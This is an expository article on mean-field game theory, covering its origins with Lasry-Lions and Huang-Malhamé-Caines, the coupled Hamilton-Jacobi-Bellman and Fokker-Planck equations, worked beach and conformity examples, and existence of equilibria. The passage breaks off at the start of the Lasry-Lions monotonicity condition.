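# Mean-field games: the Lasry-Lions model and its use for crowds, opinions and epidemics

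## Games with very many players, and what Lasry and Lions proposed

Mean-field game theory is a branch of mathematics about large populations of decision-makers. Each member plans ahead, and how well its plan turns out depends on what the population as a whole does, but no single member is big enough to change the whole. Pedestrians leaving a stadium and people deciding how much to go out during an epidemic roughly fit this description. The French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory in the mid-2000s and gave it its name. The control engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed it independently in the same period. Both groups combined game theory with an approximation that physicists use for very large numbers of particles.

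### Nash equilibrium, and why numbers hurt

A game, for a mathematician, is any situation in which each participant's cost depends on the choices of the others as well as on its own. The usual notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium, after John Nash: a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If N players choose x₁, …, x_N and player i pays F_i, the condition is one inequality per player:

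F_i(x₁, …, x_i, …, x_N) ≤ F_i(x₁, …, y, …, x_N) for every alternative y that player i could pick.

The other players' choices are the same on both sides. The outcome need not be good for anybody, as long as no player wants to change their choice alone. Such an outcome may not exist if every player must settle on a single choice. Rock-paper-scissors has none, since at least one player always wishes they had picked something else. Nash avoided this problem in his 1950 theorem by letting players randomise their choices, which game theorists call using mixed strategies.

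Games that unfold over time are much harder. Suppose N players move along a line for an hour, each steering continuously to keep their own cost low. The first player's best move depends on where the others will be later, and their decisions depend in turn on where the first player will be. The unknowns are N value functions v_i(t, x₁, …, x_N), where v_i is the lowest expected cost that player i can achieve from time t onward when the players are at x₁, …, x_N. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues, 2015) gives the N differential equations that these functions must satisfy. Every equation involves the positions of all N players, and equation i also contains the other players' value functions, because those determine how the others will move, so the equations have to be solved together.

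If each player has 100 possible positions, two players can stand in 10,000 combinations, three in a million and ten in 10²⁰, and each v_i needs a value for every combination at every instant. If the players are all alike, each one cares only how many others stand at each position, not who they are, and one function serves for everybody. Even so, ten players, far fewer than a stadium crowd, require about 4 × 10¹⁴ values per instant, or some three petabytes.

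Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) point out in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that an agent would need to know the current state of every other agent to follow the exact equilibrium strategy.

### A continuum of players

The solution is to assume infinitely many players. In 1964 the game theorist Robert Aumann modelled a market with a continuum of traders, as many as there are points on a line segment, each with zero weight. In games with such players, called nonatomic games, one player's change of strategy does not affect the aggregate. Each player can therefore treat the population's behaviour as given and choose the best response to it.

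Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's theorem to this setting and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. Finite games lack this guarantee. Roughly, the restriction is that a player's payoff depends on the others only through totals, such as the share of the population that picks each action. For example, suppose people play rock-paper-scissors against a whole population. If a third of the population always plays rock, a third paper and a third scissors, each move does equally well on average and nobody has a reason to switch. The split in the population replaces the randomising that two players would need. Schmeidler's players could already differ in their tastes. In 1984 Andreu Mas-Colell described such a game only by the distribution of tastes across the population, without tracking who holds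 which, and proved that an equilibrium exists in that form too.

No real population is a continuum, so the idealisation needs justifying. For one-shot games, Carmona (2003) proved that a strategy is an equilibrium of the continuum game exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium along a sequence of ever larger finite games, with the possible gain from switching strategies shrinking to zero. The number of players does have to be large, though. In Mynewsdesk's *Mathematics' hot topic*, a report from a 2019 science summit in Singapore, Lions recalled that he laughed when he came across a paper that applied mean-field games to Olympic sailing, and saw no way it could work. A race has a fairly small number of boats, and each considerably affects its neighbours.

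### Choosing a spot on the beach

Lions's illustration in that report is a beach on a summer day. Some stretches are close to food and drink, some are crowded, and everyone must put a towel somewhere. The theory predicts where the towels will end up if everybody chooses sensibly. It is of little use to an individual, who can see where there is room. Cardaliaguet's *Optimal Control and Mean Field Games* (2012) gives a version in which swimmers care about their distance from the sea, the car park and one another. A simpler version can be solved by hand.

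Let the beach run from x = 0, at the sea, to x = 1, at the back. The population distribution m describes how people are spread over it. It is a density: the share of people between two points equals the area under the graph of m between those points, and the total area is 1. An even spread is m(x) = 1 everywhere, and a value of 1.5 at some spot means that people there are half as densely packed again. Someone who settles at x pays

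V(x) + m(x),

where V(x) is the cost of the walk to the water and m(x) is the cost of the crowding.

If V(x) = x and people are spread evenly, a person at the water has a cost of 0 + 1 = 1 and a person at the back has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. The people at the back want to move forward, so the even spread is not an equilibrium.

At equilibrium, all occupied spots have the same cost, λ, and no empty spot has a cost below λ. To see why, suppose an occupied spot A had a higher cost than another spot B. Anyone at A could then lower their cost by moving to B, because one person has no weight and the move leaves the density at B unchanged. Conversely, if both conditions hold, nobody can lower their cost by moving, so the distribution is an equilibrium. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, states the same condition for a general cost F(x,m), requiring the equilibrium distribution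 m̄ to put people only where F(x,m̄) is at its minimum. Each individual treats m̄ as fixed when choosing a spot, whereas a coordinator placing everybody at once would have to let it vary, and would in general choose a different arrangement.

With V(x) = x, equal cost means x + m(x) = λ, so m(x) = λ − x. The area under this line from 0 to 1 is λ − 0.5, which must equal 1, so λ = 1.5 and the equilibrium is m(x) = 1.5 − x. The density falls from 1.5 at the water to 0.5 at the back, the whole beach is in use, and everyone's cost is 1.5. The average cost under the even spread was also 1.5, so in this example the equilibrium equalizes costs without lowering the average.

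With a walk four times as tiresome, V(x) = 4x. If people used the whole beach, m(x) = λ − 4x would have area λ − 2, which gives λ = 3 and an impossible density of −1 at the back. Part of the beach must therefore be empty. People occupy it only up to the point where V(x) alone equals λ, which is x = λ/4. The density is then a triangle of height λ and base λ/4, with area λ²/8. Setting this equal to 1 gives λ = √8, or about 2.83, and the last towel lies at about x = 0.71. Someone who set up alone at 0.75 would be worse off, because V(0.75) = 3.

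| Spot x | Walk, V = x | Crowding | Total | Walk, V = 4x | Crowding | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In both cases, m(x) is λ − V(x) where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The total number of people this formula gives increases with λ, so only one value of λ gives the correct total, and each beach has a single equilibrium.

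Whether the crowd has an edge depends on how people feel about crowding. In Cardaliaguet's example of a concert in a large field, people want to be near the stage, and each person's cost is |x|²/2 + log m(x), where |x| is the distance from the stage and m(x) is the density of the crowd. The equal-cost condition gives a bell curve centred on the stage, with no boundary. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as the density falls to zero, so an empty spot would be infinitely attractive, and none stays empty. On the beach, an empty spot only reduces the crowding cost to zero, which does not make up for a long walk, so the crowd has an edge.

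### Particles, and particles that plan

The beachgoers choose once, but in mean-field games people can keep moving, and the crowd changes as they do. Lasry and Lions used ideas from physics to model this.

Physicists who study a gas or a similar system face the same explosion of combinations as the game theorist, since every particle acts on every other. Their remedy, the mean-field approximation, is to let each particle respond to the average effect of all the others. A standard model for particles on a line is

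dX_i = (1/N) Σ_k b(X_i, X_k) dt + σ dW_i.

In a short time dt, particle i drifts according to the average of the pushes b from all N particles and also receives a random jolt σ dW_i. The W_i are independent Brownian motions, the standard mathematical model of continuous random movement. Their jolts average to zero and have a typical size of √dt, so over a time step of 0.01 a particle with σ = 1 shifts at random by about 0.1. Without drift, about 68 per cent of such particles lie within distance 1 of where they started after one unit of time.

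Nobody can predict where a particular particle will go, but the 68 per cent is very dependable. With a million independent particles, repeated runs would nearly always agree on it to within a tenth of a percentage point. Individual randomness averages out, and the distribution m(t,x), the density of particles at place x and time t, evolves predictably. As N grows, each particle therefore behaves as if it were alone in a field that m produces. Its equation becomes dX = b[X, m] dt + σ dW, where b[X, m] is the push averaged over m. This is the McKean-Vlasov equation. It looks circular, because m drives the particle and is also the distribution of the particle's own random position. A solution is a motion and a distribution that are consistent with each other.

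An agent in a mean-field game moves in nearly the same way, dX = a dt + σ dW, but it chooses the velocity a to keep its expected cost low. It therefore reacts to where it expects the others to be, whereas a particle reacts to where they are now. Huang, Malhamé and Caines's *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, a conference paper of December 2006, gives an example. Its agents try to stay close to a target that depends on the population average, and they are penalized for the effort of steering. An agent's best plan at time t contains a sum of the population's future behavior over all later times, with weights that shrink exponentially for times further off. The future distribution of the population therefore enters the agent's law of motion.

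Huang and colleagues also warn against treating the limiting problem as an ordinary optimisation in which the agent's choice moves m as well, even though m is by definition the distribution of X. Here m stands for everyone else, and in a large finite population one agent's change of plan has a negligible effect on everyone else. The calculation therefore has two steps. The first takes the whole future course of the distribution as given and finds the best plan for the representative agent, one typical member of the population. The second works out how the population would move if everybody followed that plan. If the result is the course assumed at the start, it is an equilibrium. The beach argument works the same way, with a spot on the sand in place of a path through time. Lasry and Lions wrote the two steps as a pair of coupled equations, one for the plan and one for the population.

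### Where the theory came from

Lasry and Lions published their proposal in two short French notes in 2006. *Jeux à champ moyen. I* treats long-run problems, which have no final date, and rigorously derives the mean-field equations from the equilibria of N players as N goes to infinity. *Jeux à champ moyen. II* treats games with a finite horizon T. It gives general results on when a solution exists and when it is unique, and interprets the equations as the solution of a single optimisation problem. Deriving the limit from the N-player game proved much harder with a finite horizon, and in 2015 Cardaliaguet and colleagues described this problem as open since Lasry and Lions's first papers.

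A longer survey followed in 2007, based on the Takagi Lectures that Lions gave in Kyoto in November 2006. All three of its examples came from economics and finance. This fits Mynewsdesk's account that the work began as a project on finance and sustainable development, with the French energy company EDF among its backers. In the same account, Lions remembered that he and Lasry "really had no clue where to start".

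Huang, Malhamé and Caines came from engineering. One of their early problems was power control in wireless networks, where each device needs a clear signal but its transmission interferes with all the others. They began with models simple enough to give explicit formulas, and in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* they extended the method to nonlinear dynamics and to populations with several classes of agent. They called the method the Nash certainty equivalence principle. In control engineering, certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were the true value, and here each agent does that with the predicted behaviour of the mass. This is practical for engineers because a device needs to observe only its own state, plus some statistics about the population, and can do the rest of the calculation itself.

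The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal had studied similar games in 1988, with a continuum of players acting over a sequence of periods. They called them anonymous sequential games. The two groups of 2006 added continuous time and agents who steer a random motion, which brought in the tools of differential equations. Later papers, including *Remarks on potential mean field games* (2024), usually trace the subject to both groups.

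## The two equations: one agent's plan and the movement of the population

The mean-field game system has two unknown functions, the population distribution m(t,x) and the value function u(t,x), which is now the lowest expected cost from time t onward for an agent at x. This section explains the equation for u, which determines an agent's plan, and then the equation for m. Both are illustrated with people who each want to end up near a target, but also near everybody else.

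### One agent and an assumed future

The representative agent's state X is a position on a line in the example, but it could just as well be an opinion. It moves as before:

dX = a dt + σ dW,

where the velocity a is the agent's control. An agent who is at x at time t has the expected cost

E [ ∫ₜᵀ ( L(Xₛ, aₛ) + f(Xₛ, m(s)) ) ds + g(X_T, m(T)) ].

E is the average over all possible jolts. L(x,a) is the cost of effort per unit of time, f(x,m) is the running cost of being at x when the population has distribution m, and g(x,m) is a one-time cost at the final time T.

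The agent needs a forecast of m(s) for every s up to T. *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory*, by Cardaliaguet and Porretta, describes the path of m at this stage as the agents' anticipation of their own future distribution. This forecast may be wrong, but it is held fixed for now, so the agent faces an ordinary optimisation problem with one decision-maker.

In the example, agents pay a²/2 per unit of time for moving, and at time T they pay

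(q/2)(X_T − b)², with b = (1 − θ)A + θM.

A is the target, M is the mean position of the population at time T, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. With θ = 0 people care only about the target, and with θ = 1 only about being close to the average. The point b is a compromise between the two, and q sets how much it matters to finish near it. (One could also charge separately for the distance from A and the distance from M, with weights 1 − θ and θ. The bill would differ only by an amount that depends on A and M, which the agent cannot change, so the best plan would be the same.)

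This cost depends on the crowd only through M, so each agent needs to predict only one number about the future distribution. Suppose q = T = A = 1, θ = 1/2, and the population starts with mean M₀ = 0. If everyone expects the mean to stay where it is, so that M = 0, they aim for b = 1/2.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

To find the best plan, split the remaining time into a short interval of length h and everything after it. Whatever the agent does in the first interval, it should behave as well as possible from then on, and u already records what that will cost. So

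u(t,x) = min over a of { [L(x,a) + f(x,m(t))] h + E u(t+h, X_{t+h}) }.

By the principle of dynamic programming, the agent can ignore its past trajectory and plan from its current position, as Cardaliaguet explains in his short course.

Over the interval the agent moves by ah plus a jolt of typical size σ√h. For small h, the average of u at the new time and place is approximately

u + h ∂ₜu + h a Du + h (σ²/2) D²u,

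where ∂ₜu is the rate at which u changes with time, Du is its slope in x and D²u is its curvature. The curvature term would be absent if the agent moved smoothly, because a step of size h has a square of size h², which is negligible. A jolt of size σ√h has a square of size σ²h, as large as the other terms. Mathematicians call this rule for random motion Itô's formula. It also has a plain meaning. If u = x² and the agent is at 0, a jolt of 0.1 to either side raises u by 0.01, so where u curves upward, randomness costs something on average even though the jolts themselves cancel out.

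Now subtract u(t,x) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink:

0 = ∂ₜu + (σ²/2) D²u + f(x,m) + min over a of [ L(x,a) + a Du ].

The last term contains the whole decision. The usual way to write it is with the Hamiltonian,

H(x,p) = max over a of [ −a p − L(x,a) ].

Here p stands for the slope Du, the extra future cost per unit of distance to the right. An agent moving at velocity a reduces its future cost at the rate −ap and incurs an effort cost L, so H is the largest net reduction in cost it can achieve per unit of time. With L = a²/2, the expression −ap − a²/2 is largest at a = −p, which gives H = p²/2. If the slope is −0.25, for instance, the agent should move right at speed 0.25. This reduces its future cost by 0.0625 per unit of time, but the effort cost is half of that, so the net reduction is 0.03125.

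With this notation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) D²u + H(x, Du) = f(x, m(t)), with u(T,x) = g(x, m(T)).

Moving all terms except the first to the right gives the rate at which the remaining cost falls over time. This rate equals the running cost f, plus the cost added by randomness, minus the cost saved by steering well.

The best control follows from the Hamiltonian:

a*(t,x) = −D_pH(x, Du(t,x)),

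where D_pH is the derivative of H with respect to p. To see why, change p slightly. The best a changes too, but at a maximum a small change in a makes no difference to first order, so H changes only through the factor −a that multiplies p. Its derivative is therefore −a*. The argument needs the best a to be unique. If agents could move at any speed up to 1 for free, H would be |p|, which has a kink at p = 0, and there all speeds are equally good.

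The argument so far derives the equation from the best plan. *Optimal Control and Mean Field Games (Part 1)* (Cardaliaguet, 2012) gives a short proof of the converse, that a solution of the equation gives the best plan. For an agent following any plan, the proof adds the agent's cost so far to the value of u at its current position. The equation implies that the expected value of this sum never falls over time, and that it stays constant if the agent uses a*. The sum starts at u(t,x), and at time T it equals the agent's total cost, including the final cost. So every plan has an expected cost of at least u(t,x), and a* has exactly that expected cost.

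Both arguments assume that u is smooth, which is often false. In a corridor with an exit at each end and no randomness, for example, a person in the exact middle is indifferent between the exits, and u has a kink there, so it has no slope. Cardaliaguet notes that u is smooth if noise acts in every direction and the Hamiltonian is smooth. Under milder conditions u solves the equation only in a weaker sense, as a viscosity solution, but there is exactly one such solution, so the equation still determines u. He also remarks that the dynamic programming principle, which looks obvious, is the hardest step to prove.

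The agent here chooses its velocity but not σ, as is usual. If it could also choose how much randomness to accept, the best choice would depend on the curvature of u as well as the slope. An agent choosing between a less random route and a more random one would take the less random one where u curves upward and the more random one where it curves downward. Mathematicians call the resulting equations fully nonlinear, and *Fully nonlinear second-order mean field games with nondifferentiable Hamiltonians* (2025) studies a steady-state version in which the Hamiltonian can have a kink where the preferred route changes.

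### Solving for the plan in the example

In the example f = 0 and H = p²/2, so the equation is

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) D²u + (Du)²/2 = 0, with u(T,x) = (q/2)(x − b)².

The final cost is quadratic in x, and it is natural to guess that u is quadratic at earlier times too. *Approachability in Population Games* (2014) describes this as a recurrent approach for quadratic costs, one that needs checking afterwards. So try

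u(t,x) = P(t)(x − b)²/2 + c(t).

The slope is P(x − b) and the curvature is P. Substituting them gives

(P² − P′)(x − b)²/2 − c′ − σ²P/2 = 0,

where the dash marks a derivative in time. This has to hold for every x, so P′ = P² and c′ = −σ²P/2. At time T the guess must match the final cost, which means P(T) = q and c(T) = 0. Working backward from there,

P(t) = q / (1 + q(T − t)) and c(t) = (σ²/2) ln(1 + q(T − t)).

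The guess works, and the best control is a* = −P(t)(x − b). Agents move toward b at a speed proportional to their distance from it. With q = T = 1, P rises from 1/2 at the start to 1 at the end, because later corrections have less time to take effect.

An agent at 0 who aims for b = 1/2 therefore sets off at speed 0.25. Without jolts, it keeps that speed and ends at 0.25, halfway to its target. It stops there because going further would take more effort than the smaller gap is worth. The dynamic programming equation can be used to check this speed. For σ = 0, the table shows the cost of using various speeds for the first 0.1 units of time and following the best plan afterwards.

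| Speed at first | Effort during the interval | Value of u at the place reached | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0658 | 0.0658 |
| 0.25 | 0.0031 | 0.0594 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0533 | 0.0658 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0421 | 0.0921 |

Noise would add the same amount to every row, so it does not affect the choice of speed here, but it does make everyone worse off. With σ = 1 the term c(0) is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. For an agent who never steered, the randomness would add 0.5 on average, so steering against it reduces the loss, even after counting the effort.

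### How the population moves

We now assume that every agent follows a*, that all agents have the same law of motion and the same costs, and that their starting points and jolts are independent. There is therefore no common noise, meaning no random shock that hits everybody at once. Since the path of m is still a fixed assumption, the agents do not react to each other at this stage. They are independent copies of one random traveller, and the share of the population in a given place equals the probability of finding that traveller there. We call the resulting distribution m̃ to distinguish it from the m that the agents assumed.

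The density m̃ in a short stretch of the line changes when people enter and leave the stretch at different rates. People cross a point at the rate a*m̃, the velocity times the density. If the density is 2 at both edges of the stretch, and people enter on the left at velocity 1 and leave on the right at velocity 0.5, then 2 people enter and 1 leaves per unit of time, so the number in the stretch grows by 1. In general, the density at a point changes at the rate −∂ₓ(a*m̃), where ∂ₓ is the rate of change along the line.

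The jolts add a second flow. They send people left and right equally often, but more people leave a dense place than leave the sparser places around it, so the net movement is from dense to sparse. This spreading changes the density at the rate (σ²/2)D²m̃, positive where the density dips below its surroundings and negative where it peaks. Adding the two and replacing a* by −D_pH gives the Fokker-Planck equation,

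∂ₜm̃ − (σ²/2) D²m̃ − ∂ₓ( m̃ D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0, with m̃(0) = m₀,

where m₀ is the initial distribution.

Cardaliaguet gets the same equation from averages. Applying Itô's formula to any smooth function φ(x) along an agent's path shows that the average of φ over the population changes at a rate equal to the average of a*φ′ + (σ²/2)φ″. Since this holds for every φ, it determines how m̃ changes. The same expression, with u in place of φ, appeared in the derivation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. That equation describes the random motion through what an agent at x can expect, and this one describes the same motion through where the agents are.

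Averages are also the quickest way through the example. With φ(x) = x, the rule gives the speed of the population's mean M̃(t):

M̃′(t) = −P(t)(M̃(t) − b).

The solution moves in a straight line from M₀ to

M̃(T) = ρb + (1 − ρ)M₀, with ρ = qT/(1 + qT).

ρ is the fraction of the distance to b that the population covers by time T. It equals 1/2 when q = T = 1 and approaches 1 as T or the final cost becomes large.

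The spread of the population follows in the same way from φ(x) = x². If everyone starts at 0 and σ = 1, the positions at time T form a bell curve with variance 1/2, compared with 1 if nobody steers. The variance does not depend on b. Conformity in this model shifts the whole crowd without pulling its members closer together, because they all head for the same point whatever θ is.

### Why one equation runs backward and the other forward

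The equation for u is solved backward from the final time T, where u equals the final cost, and dynamic programming gives u at time t from u at t + h. The equation for m̃ is solved forward from time 0, where the agents' starting positions give m̃, and their positions at t + h follow from their positions at t.

Neither equation can simply be run in the opposite direction in time. Noise smooths the population as time goes forward. With σ = 1 and no steering, a ripple in the density with a wavelength of about 0.6 shrinks by a factor of roughly 5 × 10²¹ in one unit of time. Recovering the earlier density from the later one would magnify every rounding error of that wavelength by the same factor. The equation for the value function has the opposite sign in front of its time derivative, so noise smooths the value function backward from the final time. An agent with a lot of time left faces so much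 randomness that small details of the final cost hardly matter to it.

The combined system is unusual because neither equation can be solved before the other. Computing u at time 0 requires m at all times up to T, and computing m at time T requires the slope of u at all times from 0. The same difficulty remains when the unknowns at each time are only a few numbers. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2014) treats problems with linear motion and quadratic costs, of which the example is a simple case, and finds that the population term then solves an ordinary differential equation with conditions at both time 0 and time T.

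### Closing the loop

In an equilibrium, the path m that the agents assumed and the path m̃ that they produced have to agree:

m̃(t) = m(t) for all t from 0 to T.

With that condition the equations become the mean-field game system:

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) D²u + H(x, Du) = f(x, m), with u(T,x) = g(x, m(T)),

∂ₜm − (σ²/2) D²m − ∂ₓ( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0, with m(0) = m₀.

Many texts write ν or ε for σ²/2. If the agents move in a plane or in space, Du is a list of slopes, the Laplacian (the sum of the curvatures in each direction) replaces D², and the divergence replaces ∂ₓ. If the state has only a few possible values, such as susceptible or infected, a short list of ordinary differential equations replaces each of the two equations.

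A solution (u,m) is a mean-field equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who deviates alone does not change m and cannot lower its own cost.

In the example the first attempt fails this test. The agents expected M = 0, aimed for 1/2 and ended up with a mean of 0.25. If they had expected 0.25 instead, they would have aimed for 0.625 and reached 0.3125. Repeating this gives

| Expected mean M | Point aimed for, b | Mean that results |
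| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.3125 | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.332 |

The numbers approach 1/3, and the remaining error shrinks by a factor of four each time. There is no need to iterate here, however, since one can put b = (1 − θ)A + θM into the formula for the final mean and require that M come out again:

M = ρ[(1 − θ)A + θM] + (1 − ρ)M₀,

and therefore

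M = [ ρ(1 − θ)A + (1 − ρ)M₀ ] / (1 − ρθ).

With the numbers above this is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Everyone aims for b = 2/3 and gets halfway. The product ρθ in the denominator measures the strength of the feedback. If agents raise their expectation of M by one unit, they raise their aim by θ and the outcome by ρθ, which is 1/4 here and explains the factor of four. Since ρ is below 1 and θ is at most 1, ρθ is always below 1, and the example has exactly one equilibrium. In general, a mean-field game may have no solution or more than one, and repeating best replies in this way does not always converge.

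Without conformity (θ = 0) the mean would reach 1/2. It drops to 1/3 because each person partly wants to be with the others, who are not going all the way to the target either. With θ = 0.9 the mean reaches only about 0.09, and with θ = 1 nobody has a reason to set off. Everyone would like to be nearer the target, but a person who moved closer to it alone would end up further from everybody else.

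The effect is weaker over a longer period. With θ = 1/2 and T = 100 instead of 1, the mean reaches 0.98, because people can walk slowly with almost no effort and little else keeps them from the target.

The final mean also depends on the agents anticipating M. If they instead aimed at each moment for a compromise between the target and the population's current mean, the final mean would be 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. That is short of 1/3 because they would always underestimate how far the others would go.

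The system describes agents whose expectations are already correct, and has no term for how those expectations formed. The rounds in the table are steps in calculating the solution. Every row covers the same period, from 0 to T, so the rounds don't represent people walking, learning and walking again.

### Responding to the density here, or to the crowd nearby

The conformity cost depends on m only through an average over the whole population. Cardaliaguet and Porretta call this kind of dependence nonlocal, and they call it local when the cost at x depends on the density at exactly that point. They observe that most applications in economics use averages or other summaries of m, whereas models of crowd motion very often use m(x), as in the beach example.

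A local cost and one based on the average density nearby differ little when people are spread out, but they differ greatly when people bunch. If the whole population squeezes into a stretch of length 0.01, the density there is 100, and so is a local cost f = m(x). If people instead respond to the average density within half a unit on either side, that average cannot exceed 1, however tightly they pack, and it changes gradually as one walks through the crowd.

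Cardaliaguet gives a standard nonlocal cost of this kind, which averages m over a neighbourhood and then averages the result again. This makes the mathematics easier, because f stays bounded and has a limited slope whatever m does, which keeps u well behaved too. A local cost does not guarantee these bounds, and it is undefined where m has no density, as when a group of people stands on a single spot. Which cost is more realistic depends on the application. A pedestrian looks several metres ahead, which favours an average, but contact happens at a point, and a local cost can rise without limit as space runs out.

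### Games in which agents respond to what others do

In the system above, agents respond to where the others are, but a cyclist in a group also responds to how fast the others are going. *Some Remarks on the Asymptotic Behavior of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Graber, Matter and Rosengartner, 2026) explains how the equations change if costs depend on the joint distribution of states and controls, usually written μ, which records how many agents are at each place and how fast they are moving there. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman and Fokker-Planck equations remain, with μ inside the Hamiltonian. A third condition requires μ to be the distribution that results if the agents, placed according to m, all choose their best control given μ. Because agents' speeds depend on everyone's speeds, this condition is a small equilibrium problem that must be solved at every instant, inside the larger one.

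The conformity example shows how this works. Suppose that people also dislike moving at a different pace from the rest and pay an extra (k/2)(a − ā)² per unit of time, where ā is the population's average velocity. An agent who faces the slope p now minimises

ap + a²/2 + (k/2)(a − ā)²,

and its best choice is a = (kā − p)/(1 + k). With k = 1, an agent who sees the others speed up by 0.1 speeds up by 0.05. Averaging this formula over the population gives ā = −p̄, where p̄ is the average slope, and the new cost has dropped out. The crowd's mean moves just as it did before and still ends at 1/3. What changes is how individuals behave around the mean. Someone whom the jolts have pushed away from the others corrects less strongly than before, because hurrying back means moving out of step.

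The instantaneous problem has a single solution because each agent matches only a fraction k/(1 + k) of any change in the average speed. More generally, Graber and colleagues require an agent's best control to change less than one for one with the controls of others. If agents matched every change in full, any common speed could be a solution.

### Games with no final date

Some situations have no natural end, and then neither the final cost nor the horizon T means much. The stationary version of the system, which Lasry and Lions treated in the first of their 2006 notes, describes agents who minimise their average cost per unit of time over the long run, in a population whose distribution no longer changes. It reads

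λ − (σ²/2) D²u + H(x, Du) = f(x, m),

−(σ²/2) D²m − ∂ₓ( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0,

where m has total mass 1. The time derivatives are gone, and there is a new unknown, the number λ, which is the long-run average cost. The function u now measures only how much better or worse it is to start from one place than from another.

The stationary version of the example has a running cost of (x − b)²/2 instead of a final cost, with b = (1 − θ)A + θM as before and M the mean of the stationary population. The quadratic guess works again, with P = 1 and λ = σ²/2. Agents drift towards b at a speed equal to their distance from it, and the population is a bell curve around b with variance σ²/2. Its mean M therefore equals b, which gives the closure condition M = (1 − θ)A + θM. For any θ below 1, the only solution is M = A, so conformity slows people down when time is short but does not keep their average from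 the target in the long run. If θ = 1, the condition reduces to M = M, and the population can settle around any point. *Linear-Quadratic N-person and Mean-Field Games* (2014) gives exact algebraic conditions for a stationary game of this family to have a solution with a quadratic value function and a bell-shaped population.

The stationary system also approximates games that end, if they last long enough. In his 2012 lectures Cardaliaguet reported results with Lasry, Lions and Alessio Porretta for quadratic Hamiltonians and a local cost that rises with density at no less than a fixed rate. For large T the population spends most of its time close to the stationary distribution. The gap shrinks exponentially with the distance in time from both the start and the end, and the cost per unit of time tends to λ. In the stationary example, if the game instead stops at T with no final cost, the factor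 P that governs steering is the hyperbolic tangent of T − t. It stays within half a per cent of its stationary value of 1 until three time units before the end, then falls to zero because an agent has less time left to benefit from a better position. Graber and colleagues proved a similar convergence for games of controls, though only for a particular class of Hamiltonians.

Agents may also discount the future, giving a cost less weight the later it falls. Graber and colleagues studied what happens as the discount rate grows without limit. If nothing else changes, u and its slope vanish, and agents stop steering for the sake of the future. If the cost of effort falls in the same proportion as the discount rate rises, the slope of the running cost f takes the place of the slope of u, and agents move towards wherever f is lower at the moment. Agents then no longer plan, so only the forward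 equation remains, and they react to the crowd as it is now, like the physicists' particles.

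## When an equilibrium exists, and when there is only one

In the conformity example, agents had to predict a single number, and we could show with one line of algebra that exactly one prediction is correct. In most games they have to predict the whole path of m, and there may be no correct prediction or several.

### A map from forecasts to outcomes

Let Ψ be the map that takes a forecast m to the population m̃ that results when everybody follows the best plan against m. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a path with Ψ(m) = m.

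A continuous function that sends the interval from 0 to 1 into itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point. Schauder's fixed-point theorem extends this result to sets of functions, such as sets of possible paths m. The map must be continuous, and the set must be convex (mixtures of two members also belong to it) and compact. Compactness means roughly that any infinite sequence of members must cluster around at least one member. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, even a closed and bounded set can lack this property.

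Cardaliaguet gives the proof for H = p²/2 with noise. He assumes that the costs f and g stay between −C and C for some constant C, and that they change by at most C for each unit the agent moves or the population moves on average. He also assumes that g is smooth in x and that the initial distribution has a smooth density and a finite variance.

1. If an agent starts one unit further to the right and makes the same moves, its running cost changes by at most C per unit of time and its final cost by at most C. The slope of u is therefore at most (1 + T)C, and nobody walks faster than that, whatever the forecast.
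2. With a limit on speed, the population cannot change abruptly or spread out without limit. The paths m that respect suitable limits of both kinds form a convex, compact set, and Ψ sends this set into itself.
3. Ψ is continuous. Similar forecasts lead to similar costs, similar slopes of u and so similar outcomes. Noise helps here because it keeps u smooth, so that each place has one best speed. For the quadratic Hamiltonian, the substitution w = exp(−u/σ²) even turns the equation for u into a linear one.
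4. Schauder's theorem now gives a fixed point.

The argument does not identify the equilibrium or show how many there are, and it can break down if its assumptions fail. Without noise, for example, a slightly different forecast can send a whole group to the other exit, so Ψ may jump. Mészáros and Osborne (2026), in *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity*, describe existence in games without noise as much more intricate. Proving existence there usually takes further assumptions, such as that the population starts within a bounded region.

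Some games allow a different existence proof, which minimises a single quantity. In the beach example, this quantity is ∫ (V m + m²/2) dx. Moving a few people from one spot to another changes it by their number times the difference in cost between the two spots. Nobody can gain by moving when the quantity is smallest, so a minimiser is an equilibrium. Games with such a quantity are called potential games. *A variational mean field game of controls with free final time* (Mazanti, Pfeiffer and Sadeghi Arjmand, 2026) uses a potential to prove existence for a crowd heading for an exit. Each person's cost depends on where nearby people are and how they are moving, and people leave the game when they reach the exit. The equilibria are exactly the critical points of the potential. The potential need not be convex, so it may have several critical points, and whether the equilibrium is unique remains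 open.

### Lasry-Lions monotonicity

Lasry and Lions's condition for uniqueness is that, for any two distributions m₁ and m₂,

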